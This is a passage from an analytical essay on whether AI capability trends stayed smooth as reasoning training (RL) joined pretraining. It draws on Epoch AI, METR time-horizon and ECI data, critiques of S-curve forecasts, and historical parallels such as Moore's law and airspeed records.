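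Reinforcement learning (RL) gives a model little information. A 10,000-token attempt is graded only once, as right or wrong, whereas in pretraining the model is corrected at every token. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining per unit of computing power.

The early gains took little extra compute only because companies had started with so little RL. In Ord's example, ten times as much RL adds less than a tenth to total training compute and brings the same benefit as tripling the tokens in every answer. This changes once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, which a chart from xAI suggested had happened with Grok 4 in July 2025. At that point, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord estimates that an improvement as large as a GPT generation would take a million times as much RL. In November 2025 he expected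 another jump or two in reasoning ability, after which companies would have to rely on test-time compute and pay for it with every use.

Epoch AI had also expected RL scaling to slow down. Once RL compute reached the limit of what companies could spend on training, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. Tenfold growth every four months adds up to three factors of ten a year, while fourfold annual growth is only 0.6 of a factor of ten. If the gains follow a straight line on a logarithmic axis, the yearly gain from extra RL compute would fall to a fifth. Plotted against time, RL would seem to have hit a ceiling even though its returns to compute had not changed.

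In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that RL's gains come largely from longer answers, but objects to the 10,000-fold figure because it comes from a few points on charts whose axes had no numbers. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of its spending, and better methods can change the slope. Khatri and colleagues' recipe has more than twice the slope of an earlier standard method, though at a much smaller scale than o1.

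Epoch AI also doubts that long answers will stay expensive. Reaching 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took about 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five to tenfold a year, but warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to look better on benchmarks than in use. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* also disagrees with Ord. One of its readers suggested checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete.

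Ord's arithmetic about budgets holds up better than his forecast. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase is expensive whatever the exact slope. But he treated pretraining as stalled and the base model as roughly fixed, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly three months after he wrote. If the chess results carry over, each tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance more with the newer base models than it did with o1's.

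### Successor or multiplier

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that sometimes "a new type of scaling is added to the training process". "Added" fits the evidence better than the idea that RL replaced pretraining. A company can vary the two separately, and GPT-4o and o3 show how much it can gain from RL while pretraining stays the same. But in chess and mathematics the return on RL grew with pretraining, and where Shen and colleagues could measure the ceiling of RL, it rose with pretraining too. Pachocki and Raschka also treat pretraining as the foundation for later training.

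Reasoning training is therefore better described as a multiplier on pretraining than as its successor. Ge and colleagues were right to multiply their two components, although the chess results suggest that the multiplier itself depends on the base model. The second premise is correct that reasoning training is a separate input, but probably wrong that it has a separate ceiling.

A multiplier can still drive progress for a long time by itself. OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 while its pretraining loss was nearly flat, and their ECI scores rose from 143 to 147 to 150. The second gain was smaller than the first, over about the same number of months. This might be an early sign that the base model limits further gains, but the difference is within the uncertainty of the scores.

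Dependence between pretraining and RL also changes how their curves combine. Independent methods can fail without affecting each other, but if pretraining multiplies the gains from RL, a long pause in pretraining eventually limits RL as well, and a better base model improves both at once. OpenAI could test whether the chess result holds at full scale by applying o3's RL to one of its 2026 base models.

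## Whether overall progress stayed smooth through the change of method

The third premise of the S-curve argument is that overall progress stayed smooth when reasoning training arrived. Because reasoning training multiplied what pretraining had already achieved, progress could have jumped, sped up or continued as before. It stayed smooth in the sense that no single model leapt far ahead of the trend, but the trend became about twice as steep.

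### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most careful test of the premise. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a programming test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. Three use straight lines: a single line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a line that may bend once if the data justify it. The other five curve upwards, from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. None of the eight is an S-curve, so the study compares steady progress with kinds of acceleration and provides little evidence about a possible ceiling.

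A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later models. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with all later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the data. The main score was the typical error over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out any single model changed which curve came first.

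On three of the four measures, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models start with a jump above the older line and then improve two to three times as fast. Several of the upward curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the study is much better evidence that progress sped up than for any particular rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their RL at conditions as restricted as WeirdML's. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

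The three measures that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and RL works best. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. It also cautions against attributing the whole speedup to reasoning. Companies began to use more RL, more test-time compute and written-out reasoning within the same few months, and a trend line can't separate their effects.

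### The size of the jump and the change of slope

A trend can break by jumping, when one model brings several years of progress at once, or by bending, when the yearly rate of progress rises. Dividing the unexpected part of a gain by the earlier yearly rate gives the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. The size of a bend is the ratio of the new rate to the old one.

Epoch AI's list of ECI scores allows both calculations. Models without reasoning training gained about 6 points a year. The table shows every new best score between GPT-3.5 and the end of 2025 that beat the previous best by more than 2.5 points. The last column shows how much of each gain exceeded what that rate would have produced since the previous best, converted into years.

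| Model | Date | Gain in points | Time since previous best | Years ahead of the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 7.2 | 12 months | 0.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 4.0 | 11 days | 0.6 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 4.1 | 3.6 months | 0.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 5.9 | 3.2 months | 0.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.7 | 7 days | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3.7 | 1.4 months | 0.5 |

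The largest surprise was o1, whose gain equaled about eight months of earlier progress. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had no reasoning training, gained nearly as much. The uncertainty in a single score is often as large as these gains, but no gain in the list looks like a leap of several years.

The clearest interruption in progress came before reasoning models. Between March 2023 and April 2024 the best score rose by only 1.5 points, when the earlier rate would have added more than 6. The stall may have been smaller than it looks, because GPT-4's score is very uncertain and Epoch AI rates the June 2023 version about 4 points lower than the March one. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a conventional pretrained model, ended the stall four months before o1 appeared.

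From o1 to Gemini 3 Pro, the best ECI score rose by about 13 points a year, slightly more than twice the old rate. Epoch AI's fit shows the ECI speeding up by 90 per cent in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. This early date does not rule out reasoning as the cause, because the fit uses two connected lines and so cannot represent a sudden jump. If the score jumped by 3 points in September 2024 and then rose by 13 a year instead of 6, the later line, extended backwards, would meet the earlier one 3/7 of a year before the jump, in April.

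A bend in the trend need not count as a break in continuity for Christiano, whose definition of a slow takeoff allows growth to accelerate as long as a slower doubling comes first. It matters more to a forecaster. Someone who extended the old rate from Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 would have expected a score of about 141 in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, which the old rate would not have reached for more than another two years. The bend caused a larger forecasting error than any of the jumps did.

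The third premise is therefore only partly true, because progress sped up, though without a sudden jump. The new method more than made up for the slowdown in pretraining, and nobody could have predicted the size of the increase from the earlier trend.

### METR's time horizons

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. That change raises yearly growth from 3.3-fold to tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, the slope has almost doubled, much as it has for the ECI.

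METR dates the one-hour horizon to about March 2025, and on its newer and harder tasks the best public models now reach up to 27 hours. That is nearly five doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The difference between 4.2 and 3.6 months shows roughly how much the estimate depends on the tasks and the period.

The biggest single step in this record is also modest on a logarithmic scale. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, compares Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours, with Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later and had a horizon of about twelve hours. At the seven-month pace, that gain would have taken almost nine months, so Opus 4.6 was roughly half a year ahead of the old trend. However, the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than two years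 of progress at the old pace.

The interval is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the newest models failed. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that its older task suite gives unreliable results above 16 hours. METR (2026) found that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent but had less effect on earlier ones, so the mistake had distorted the trend's slope as well as its level.

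The trend has nevertheless held up better under reanalysis than the individual horizons have. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the whole trend line moves up or down but its slope does not change. The slope would change if METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test that.

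Equal steps on the logarithmic scale may also differ in difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* re-estimates the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 models and finds that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. If horizons doubled every seven months until they reached one hour in March 2025, the best models went from 2 minutes to 30 between about May 2022 and August 2024. Their horizons then began to lengthen faster just as each doubling became harder. A plot of the difficulty of tasks that models can complete would probably bend more sharply in 2024 than METR's plot does.

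### The forecast that progress would level off

Ge and colleagues challenged METR's exponential most directly. They had fitted both a single S-curve and a product of two, one for base models and one for reasoning. They phrased the title of their February 2026 preprint as a question about whether AI capabilities were increasing exponentially, but titled the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

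Ge and colleagues argue that base models improved exponentially until further scaling became too expensive, and that reasoning then kept overall capability rising. In their view, METR's straight line rests on the assumption that new breakthroughs will keep arriving. Reasoning would be the latest of these, and once its own S-curve levelled off, progress would end unless another breakthrough as large followed. They leave it to others to judge whether that is likely.

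METR had avoided S-curves because it saw no sign of a slowdown and because early data can't show where a curve will level off. Ge and colleagues replied that their single S-curve had already passed its inflection point, in June 2025. Within their two-part model, S-curves fitted far better than exponentials, with a mean squared error of 204 against 2,875. But they measured the error in minutes of task length, so a curve could score well by closely fitting the few newest models, whose horizons of hours gave them much more weight than all the early ones.

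The single S-curve failed almost at once. METR's figures are about 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 137 minutes for GPT-5 in August, so the curve's midpoint in June was around two hours and its ceiling around four. METR added Opus 4.5, at about five hours, a month after the preprint's data stopped and seven weeks before the preprint's date. Eleven days after the preprint, METR added Opus 4.6, and even the bottom of that model's interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

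Scott Alexander recounts the episode on Astral Codex Ten, with a chart by the user Tenobrus that compares the next model with the forecast. He accepts that every exponential must flatten eventually, but criticizes people for expecting it to flatten at the moment they happen to be looking. He asks anyone who predicts a ceiling to explain what would cause it, as an engineer could for ramjets.

The two-part model matched METR's exponential until July 2026, then fell below it. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Horizons reached up to 27 hours in November, so the two-part model was also too low, though the comparison is less certain because METR had changed its tasks.

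The loss data contradict the model most plainly on its estimate that base abilities passed their midpoint in November 2024. A defender could say that the model allowed for a new breakthrough and that one came in 2026. OpenAI's rapid fall in pretraining loss might qualify. But if any later gain counts as a new breakthrough, no result could refute the forecast.

### Why loss broke trend and capability scores did not

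Cotra and colleagues showed that OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster in February 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index, the MCI, has a break at that point. This is surprising, because a better base model should make a better product. Three METR researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered an explanation on 5 December 2026 in a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

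According to Techkoll, models also differ in how effectively they use a large number of output tokens. A company can improve this without changing the base model much, and benchmark scores will rise while loss stays flat. The ECI and MCI let models write as much as is useful, so both kinds of progress count. The balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models over time.

Suppose an index rises by 13 points a year. In 2025, better base models might have contributed 1 of those points and better use of tokens the other 12. If the contribution from base models grew to 7 points in 2026, the total would stay at 13 only if the contribution from token use fell to 6. The hypothesis therefore holds only if one kind of progress slowed down at about the time the other sped up.

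That is less of a coincidence than it sounds. RL spending could grow very quickly only until it became a large part of the budget, which Epoch AI expected to happen around this time. OpenAI also moved researchers and chips back to pretraining, so they were no longer available for RL. Kaplan describes the other half of the pattern at Anthropic, saying that large-scale RL brought big gains on the ECI and other measures with almost no change in loss. WeirdML also loosely fits the pattern, since it allows only five submissions and so gives a model less opportunity to benefit from working longer.

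More mundane explanations are also possible. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, while the indexes cover many subjects. The ECI also includes every company, so a change at OpenAI may not show in the top score while Anthropic leads. The METR researchers' idea would be cheap to test. If they are right, OpenAI's models should show a clear break in 2026 when they have to answer within a few hundred tokens, and the break should fade as the limit rises. If no break appeared at any limit, that would count against the hypothesis.

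If the hypothesis holds, the index of 2026 is steady because two large changes happened to offset each other. A stack of S-curves would look like this in favourable conditions. The offset also means that a straight line on the ECI is weak evidence that the underlying methods are advancing steadily.

### How measures make progress look smooth

Composite scores do some of the smoothing by design. Epoch AI's mathematics index, for example, assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

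p = σ(a(θ − b))

where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the logistic function. Epoch AI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best match all the results together. The ECI similarly condenses many benchmarks into one number, so a leap in one subject moves it only a little. The small reasoning model o3-mini was far ahead of GPT-4.5 in competition mathematics and far behind it on short factual questions, and their ECI scores are 141 and 137. An observer who cared only about mathematics saw a revolution, and the index recorded about eight months of progress.

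The way an index is built can also create a bend in the trend. If researchers respond to reasoning models by writing many new tests of reasoning, the index gives more weight to the skill that is improving fastest. The ECI, the mathematics index and the time horizon could all share this bias, so their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

Whether a line bends depends on whether the chart uses a linear or a logarithmic scale, and neither is wrong. On a linear scale of hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was a little over one doubling. Stretching an axis by the right amount at each point can straighten any rising curve. It can also make a true jump look smaller but can't remove it, which is a good reason to consider jumps and bends separately.

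Plots of the best score so far can never go down, and they leave out every model that fails to take the lead. GPT-4.5, a major disappointment of early 2025, doesn't appear on such a plot of the ECI because o1 had scored 5 points higher two months earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist separates the ECI record by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) and finds that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no speed-up that year. Their progress sped up in late 2025, also roughly twofold, which allowed Anthropic to catch up and take the lead.

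On this reading, each company went through its own abrupt change, and the industry's trend line bent only once because the leading company changed. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL reached Anthropic later, whereas many others credit coding agents with speeding up the company's research. Either way, competition between several companies smooths overall progress, even if the plot hides abrupt changes at individual companies. A stall at one company matters less when another is ready to overtake it.

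The choice of models can matter as much as the choice of company. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models several times, including without trend lines, with only public models, and with only the Opus series. METR had argued against a jump alone as the explanation. dprkay thinks the data also fit a jump when Claude Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. With so few points, the choice of which models to include can support either interpretation.

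Frequent releases also make the steps smaller. If OpenAI and its rivals had released nothing between GPT-4o and o3, the ECI record would show a single step as large as three years of earlier progress, but the o1 models came out in between. Epoch AI partly addressed this problem by drawing straight lines between releases and judging the curves day by day, so that a period with many releases would not be mistaken for one of fast progress, and its conclusions held. The small steps are not only an artefact of the chart, since customers could use o1 before o3 existed. Christiano's argument depends on the world getting a weaker version first and having some time to react.

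All of these measures come from tests, and AI may do much better on tests than at real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside their own companies. He calculates that the projected horizon for September 2026 is 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections imply.

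The tasks differ so much that the ratios are hard to interpret. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas a company's own work depends on context and sometimes on things that nobody can do. The slower growth is the more serious challenge, because a constant difference in difficulty wouldn't change the growth rate. Still, the data cover only four months, long after the bend, so they can't show whether AI's usefulness at real work also grew faster in 2024, or changed at all when the test scores did.

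## Moore's law and other technologies that moved from one method to the next

Moore's law is the usual precedent for the idea that a series of methods can keep a trend smooth. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, although chipmakers have replaced nearly every part of the manufacturing process. Processor speed has improved much less regularly, and so have many other technologies.

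### What Moore's law measures

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, began with a question about cost. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, estimated how many components a chip should have for each one to be as cheap as possible. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of making it, but it also raises the chance that a flaw in the silicon ruins the whole chip. In a simple version of this trade-off, the share of chips that work is e^(−n/n₀), where n is the number of components and n₀ is larger when flaws are rarer. The cost per working component is then proportional to

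e^(n/n₀) / n

which is lowest when n = n₀. If n₀ is 50, a component costs 21 per cent more than the minimum on a chip with 25 components and 36 per cent more on a chip with 100. Engineers who halve the rate of flaws double the best number.

In 1965, Moore put the number of components on a chip at about 50. He observed that it had doubled roughly every year and predicted that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. According to Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Moore started counting with a single-transistor chip from 1959, and 16 doublings from one give 65,536.

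In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) found that growth had kept close to the predicted line, but he expected each doubling to take about two years by the end of the decade. Tuomi points out that Moore had also switched from plotting the chips that were cheapest per component to plotting the most complex chips anyone could make. Other people later applied the name "Moore's law" to processor performance and to computing power per dollar, often with a doubling time of 18 months. WikiChip, an online reference on chips, lists performance and clock frequency among the common misreadings of the law.

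### The methods behind the transistor count

Moore divided the growth between 1959 and 1975 into three factors. Chips became about 20 times larger in area, finer lines made components about 32 times denser, and the remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called circuit and device cleverness, such as wasting less space on isolation and wiring. The three factors multiply to about 64,000, or 16 doublings, and cleverness accounted for about 6.6 of those doublings.

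Moore thought that clever design was nearly exhausted as a source of gains and could increase the number of components per chip by at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone had doubled that number every 1.7 years, close to his new forecast of every two years. Moore's law is the most famous case of stacked S-curves, but early in its history the largest source of gains levelled off, nothing of the same size replaced it, and growth slowed to about half its former rate.

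Tuomi doubts that cleverness, the largest source, contributed as much as Moore calculated. Moore had measured the area and the lines, and he attributed the rest of the increase to cleverness. His last data point was a 16,384-bit memory chip, which he plotted at about 32,000 components but counted as about 64,000 in his calculation. With 32,000 components, cleverness would have contributed a factor of 50 instead of 100.

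The timing of the slowdown also surprised Moore. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) explains that Moore was counting on a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, to provide the last gains from cleverness over the next few years. The device turned out to be too sensitive to natural background radiation, and growth slowed almost immediately.

Chipmakers have changed methods many times since then:

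| Period | Change | How it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s and 1980s | Industry settles on MOS transistors, and later on a low-power version called CMOS | Rival designs had flaws that ruled them out for complex chips |
| 1980s to 2000s | Photolithography, which prints circuits with light, moves to shorter wavelengths | Finer lines from the same basic process |
| 2007 | New insulating materials inside the transistor | Less current leaks away as transistors shrink |
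| 2011–2012 | Transistors built as upright fins | Better control of leakage at smaller sizes |
| 2019 | Extreme ultraviolet light in mass production | Finer lines with fewer printing steps |
| 2022 | Gates that surround the transistor's channel | Further shrinking after fins |

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, or about one every two years. About six of them came from making the chip larger, since the H100 has nearly 70 times the area of the 4004.

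Predictions of when each method would run out were often wrong. Mollick reports that the industry expected photolithography to stop being useful by the mid-1980s, and some firms spent heavily on replacements they didn't need. The industry also hoped to use extreme ultraviolet light by the mid-2000s, but it arrived more than a decade late. In the meantime, chipmakers printed each layer in several passes with the older light. Engineers thus met the spacing rule for S-curves without planning to, by extending the old curve until the new one was ready.

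The delay still hurt individual companies. Intel tried to make its 10-nanometre chips without the new light and reached volume production about three years late, while the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC moved ahead. Intel's stall hardly shows on a chart of the industry's best chip, much as a single laboratory's stall doesn't show on a chart of the best AI model.

### The end of Dennard scaling

For three decades smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to C · V² · f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. If engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage by a factor k, capacitance falls by k and the clock can run k times faster, so power per transistor changes by

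(1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k²

The area of a transistor also falls by a factor of k², so each square millimetre of chip produces the same heat as before. With k = 1.4, a new generation had twice as many transistors per square millimetre that ran 40 per cent faster and needed no extra cooling.

This relationship, known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s because transistors leaked too much current when switched off, and lowering the voltage further would have made the leakage worse. With a fixed voltage, the same calculation gives (1/k) × k = 1, so power per transistor no longer falls and heat per square millimetre doubles with each generation. Even at the same clock speed, heat rises by 40 per cent.

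Clock speeds rose from 0.74 megahertz in Intel's 4004 to 3.8 gigahertz in its Pentium 4 in 2004, doubling every 2.7 years on average. Intel then cancelled a 4-gigahertz version and turned to chips with two processors, or cores. Twenty years later the fastest desktop chips ran at about 6 gigahertz, when the old trend would have taken them past 600.

Extra cores only help with work that can run in parallel. If a tenth of a program has to run step by step, eight cores make it 4.7 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Speed gains therefore slowed sharply after 2004 for people using ordinary office software, while people training neural networks, which divide easily into parallel calculations, barely noticed a change. Transistor counts stayed on trend, so whether chip progress was smooth in the 2000s depends on whether one plots transistor counts or speed,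 and, for speed, on the kind of program.

### A shared plan and a growing workforce

Planning was one of two advantages that helped the chip industry keep the line straight. From the 1990s until 2016, experts from chipmakers and their suppliers published a common roadmap that set technical targets for about 15 years ahead. According to Tuomi, the 2001 edition, which extended to 2016, assumed that something like Moore's law would continue but warned that most known techniques would be at or near their limits within 10 to 15 years. A company that made printing machines or chemicals could see when the industry would need its next product and start work long before.

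Mollick finds that firms had a similar habit of planning before any formal roadmap existed. Research took so long that they had to anticipate when their current methods would become inadequate. He calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, helped by foreign competition and by the industry having settled on a few standard products. Tuomi does not think the law drove anything. He argues that the industry had unusual economic conditions, in which the supply of technology set the pace more than users' needs did. On either account, progress was smooth because of how the industry worked, so other technologies that move from one method to the next won't necessarily progress as smoothly.

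The other advantage was a steadily growing research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that maintaining the pace of Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The curve looks steady because companies kept adding researchers as each step became harder.

### Kurzweil's longer curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the argument to the whole history of computing. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plots the calculations per second that $1,000 could buy from around 1900 and divides the record into five successive paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last. Kurzweil argues that when a paradigm nears its limits, the pressure to find a successor grows, so the overall curve continues upwards.

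This is the most ambitious form of the S-curve argument, and the main objection is that he chose the examples afterwards. A historian looking for machines that mark the progress of computing will pick the ones that advanced it and leave out those that disappointed their builders, along with technologies that never had a successor. The chart's scale also makes jumps and stalls look small. When the vertical axis covers fifteen factors of ten and the horizontal axis covers a century, a tenfold jump takes up a fifteenth of the height and a five-year stall takes up a twentieth of the width.

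Something similar demonstrably happened with Moore's law. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968. Mollick explains that Moore left them out because no product of those years came close to the complexity that manufacturing allowed. That was reasonable for a graph of what factories could do. But Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, reproduced the graph in two popular articles in 1977 without this explanation, and readers took it for a record of uninterrupted growth. Including the missing chips would have made the line much less regular. Tuomi goes further and argues that people have repeatedly reinterpreted both the law and its evidence to make the two agree.

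The objection weakens Kurzweil's claim that the curve was smooth. It is less effective against his claim that the curve rose, since no choice of machines could make a century of enormous improvement look like stagnation. His prediction that a successor will appear under pressure is harder to assess from computing alone, because in computing a successor has always appeared.

### Steps and plateaus

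In 2005, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis made a more systematic study of 14 technologies and found that performance improved in irregular steps separated by long plateaus, rather than along the S-curves that the textbook account predicts. Sood, James and colleagues extended the work in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012) to 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded each year's best commercial product, judged by the attribute that mattered most to buyers, such as light per watt.

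The researchers then held back the last five years of each record and tested how well nine models predicted them. Their own "step and wait" model estimates how large the next improvement will be and how long it will take. With no other information about the technologies, its median error was 0.20 on a logarithmic scale, against 0.27 for a logistic curve and 0.45 for an exponential. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.24, better than either smooth curve. When the models also used facts such as the number of competing technologies, the step model's error fell to 0.13 and the logistic curve's rose to 0.31. On a second measure, the error as a percentage of performance, the step model only tied with several of the others.

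The time between improvements varied greatly across technologies. Magnetic storage improved about every 15 months on average, and incandescent lamps about every 20 years. Optical storage went about 11 years between steps, but each step more than tripled its capacity. Only fibre optics and wireless data transfer came close to the pace of the popular version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months.

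Annual records of products will show some steps because companies release products on particular days, and the best one stays the best until another beats it. Release dates can't explain waits of a decade or two between steps. The results also concern single technologies, and the sum of several can be smoother than any of them, so the results are stronger evidence against the assumption that each method follows an S-curve than against a smooth total. But they make it harder to trust a forecast that depends on the next step arriving on time.

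### The airspeed record

Aircraft speed records show how progress can stop when no new method replaces the old one. Propeller planes held the record until 1945, when jets took it. The Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird, an American spy plane, set the current record in 1976. At high speed its engines worked partly as ramjets, using the plane's motion to compress the incoming air.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examines air speed records from 1903 to 1976. It finds one jump of more than ten years of progress, in 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, beat the record by up to 19 years of progress at the earlier rate. The switch to jets produced no jump that large. After the 1956 record, the rate of progress rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year. Had the record kept climbing at that pace after 1976, it would now be about 8,600 miles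 per hour instead of 2,193.

Engineers already had a faster method but lacked a use for it. The rocket-powered X-15, launched from a bomber, reached 4,520 miles per hour in 1967. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that satellites replaced the Blackbird for reconnaissance, and doubts that a faster airliner would find a market, since the supersonic Concorde was uneconomical. Another reader finds decades without progress in transport hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's law. A defender of Kurzweil could answer that satellites are the successor and that "speed of reconnaissance" never stalled, but this saves the law only by switching to a different quantity after the old one stopped rising.

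### Counting jumps in the historical record

A few well-known cases can't show how often technologies jump. To look for a base rate, AI Impacts collected 21 cases that seemed likely to contain jumps and tracked 38 related trends. It measured each jump in years of earlier progress, the same unit used for the ECI scores above. For example, if a trend rises by two units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to count as robust.

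| Type of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 88 | 20 of 38 |
| More than 100 years | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| More than 100 years, and robust | 14 | 12 of 38 |

The 14 in the last row came from ten events, because one invention can affect several trends. Nuclear weapons increased the energy per weight of explosive by roughly 7,000 years' worth of progress. Neither chess programs between 1984 and 2018 nor particle accelerators had a jump worth even ten years of progress.

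AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound because it chose trends that looked discontinuous. The average trend had about 0.001 robust jumps per year that were equal to a century or more of progress, or about a 1 per cent chance of such a jump per decade. This rate is less dependable than the count of trends, since some of the records cover thousands of years with little data.

Whether the survey finds a discontinuity also depends on the measure and on how the earlier trend is extended. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put the speed of messages more than 2,000 years ahead of trend in 1858, but the amount of information that telecommunications could carry over a given distance rose from 1840 to 2015 without ever jumping ten years ahead of trend, including during the change from copper to optical fibre. On one measure, the size of Royal Navy ships had 11 discontinuities if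 the earlier trend is extended as a straight line or an exponential, and none if it is extended as a hyperbola.

New methods often changed the rate of progress as well. After the printing press, the number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. Superconductors carry current without resistance below a certain temperature. The highest such temperature known rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a new family of superconductors appeared in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. AI's faster progress since 2024 is a mild example of such a change.

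The survey has two limitations as a base rate for AI. It measures jumps in years of earlier progress, and AI was already improving so fast that a ten-year jump would have been very large, about 60 points on the ECI at the pace before reasoning models. By comparison, o1 beat expectations by eight months of progress. The survey also doesn't count stalls, such as fifty years without a new airspeed record, so it can't be used to estimate how often a successor arrives late or never.

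### How closely AI resembles chipmaking

Both trends depend on growing inputs, but AI's have grown much faster. The research effort behind chips doubled about once a decade, which chip sales could pay for. The computing power used for AI training has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $1 trillion in five years if the price of computing stayed constant, and in less than seven if each dollar bought 40 per cent more computing every year. AI companies can't rely on the steady growth in inputs that sustained Moore's law for fifty years.

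AI has no counterpart to the chip industry's roadmap. Scaling laws let a company predict its own pretraining loss, and chipmakers and data-centre builders plan years ahead. But leading laboratories develop new training methods in secret, and suppliers in 2020 had no public document telling them to prepare for reasoning models in 2024. Unscheduled methods can arrive early or late, so AI progress is likely to be more uneven than growth in transistor counts.

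The incentives to improve AI are much more like those for chips than those for aircraft. Mollick describes the demand for memory chips as almost bottomless, and buyers have so far wanted nearly every improvement in AI that they could afford. The exception is GPT-4.5, which, like Concorde, cost too much to run for what it offered. Demand for cheaper and more capable models continued, whereas few passengers wanted another way to fly faster.

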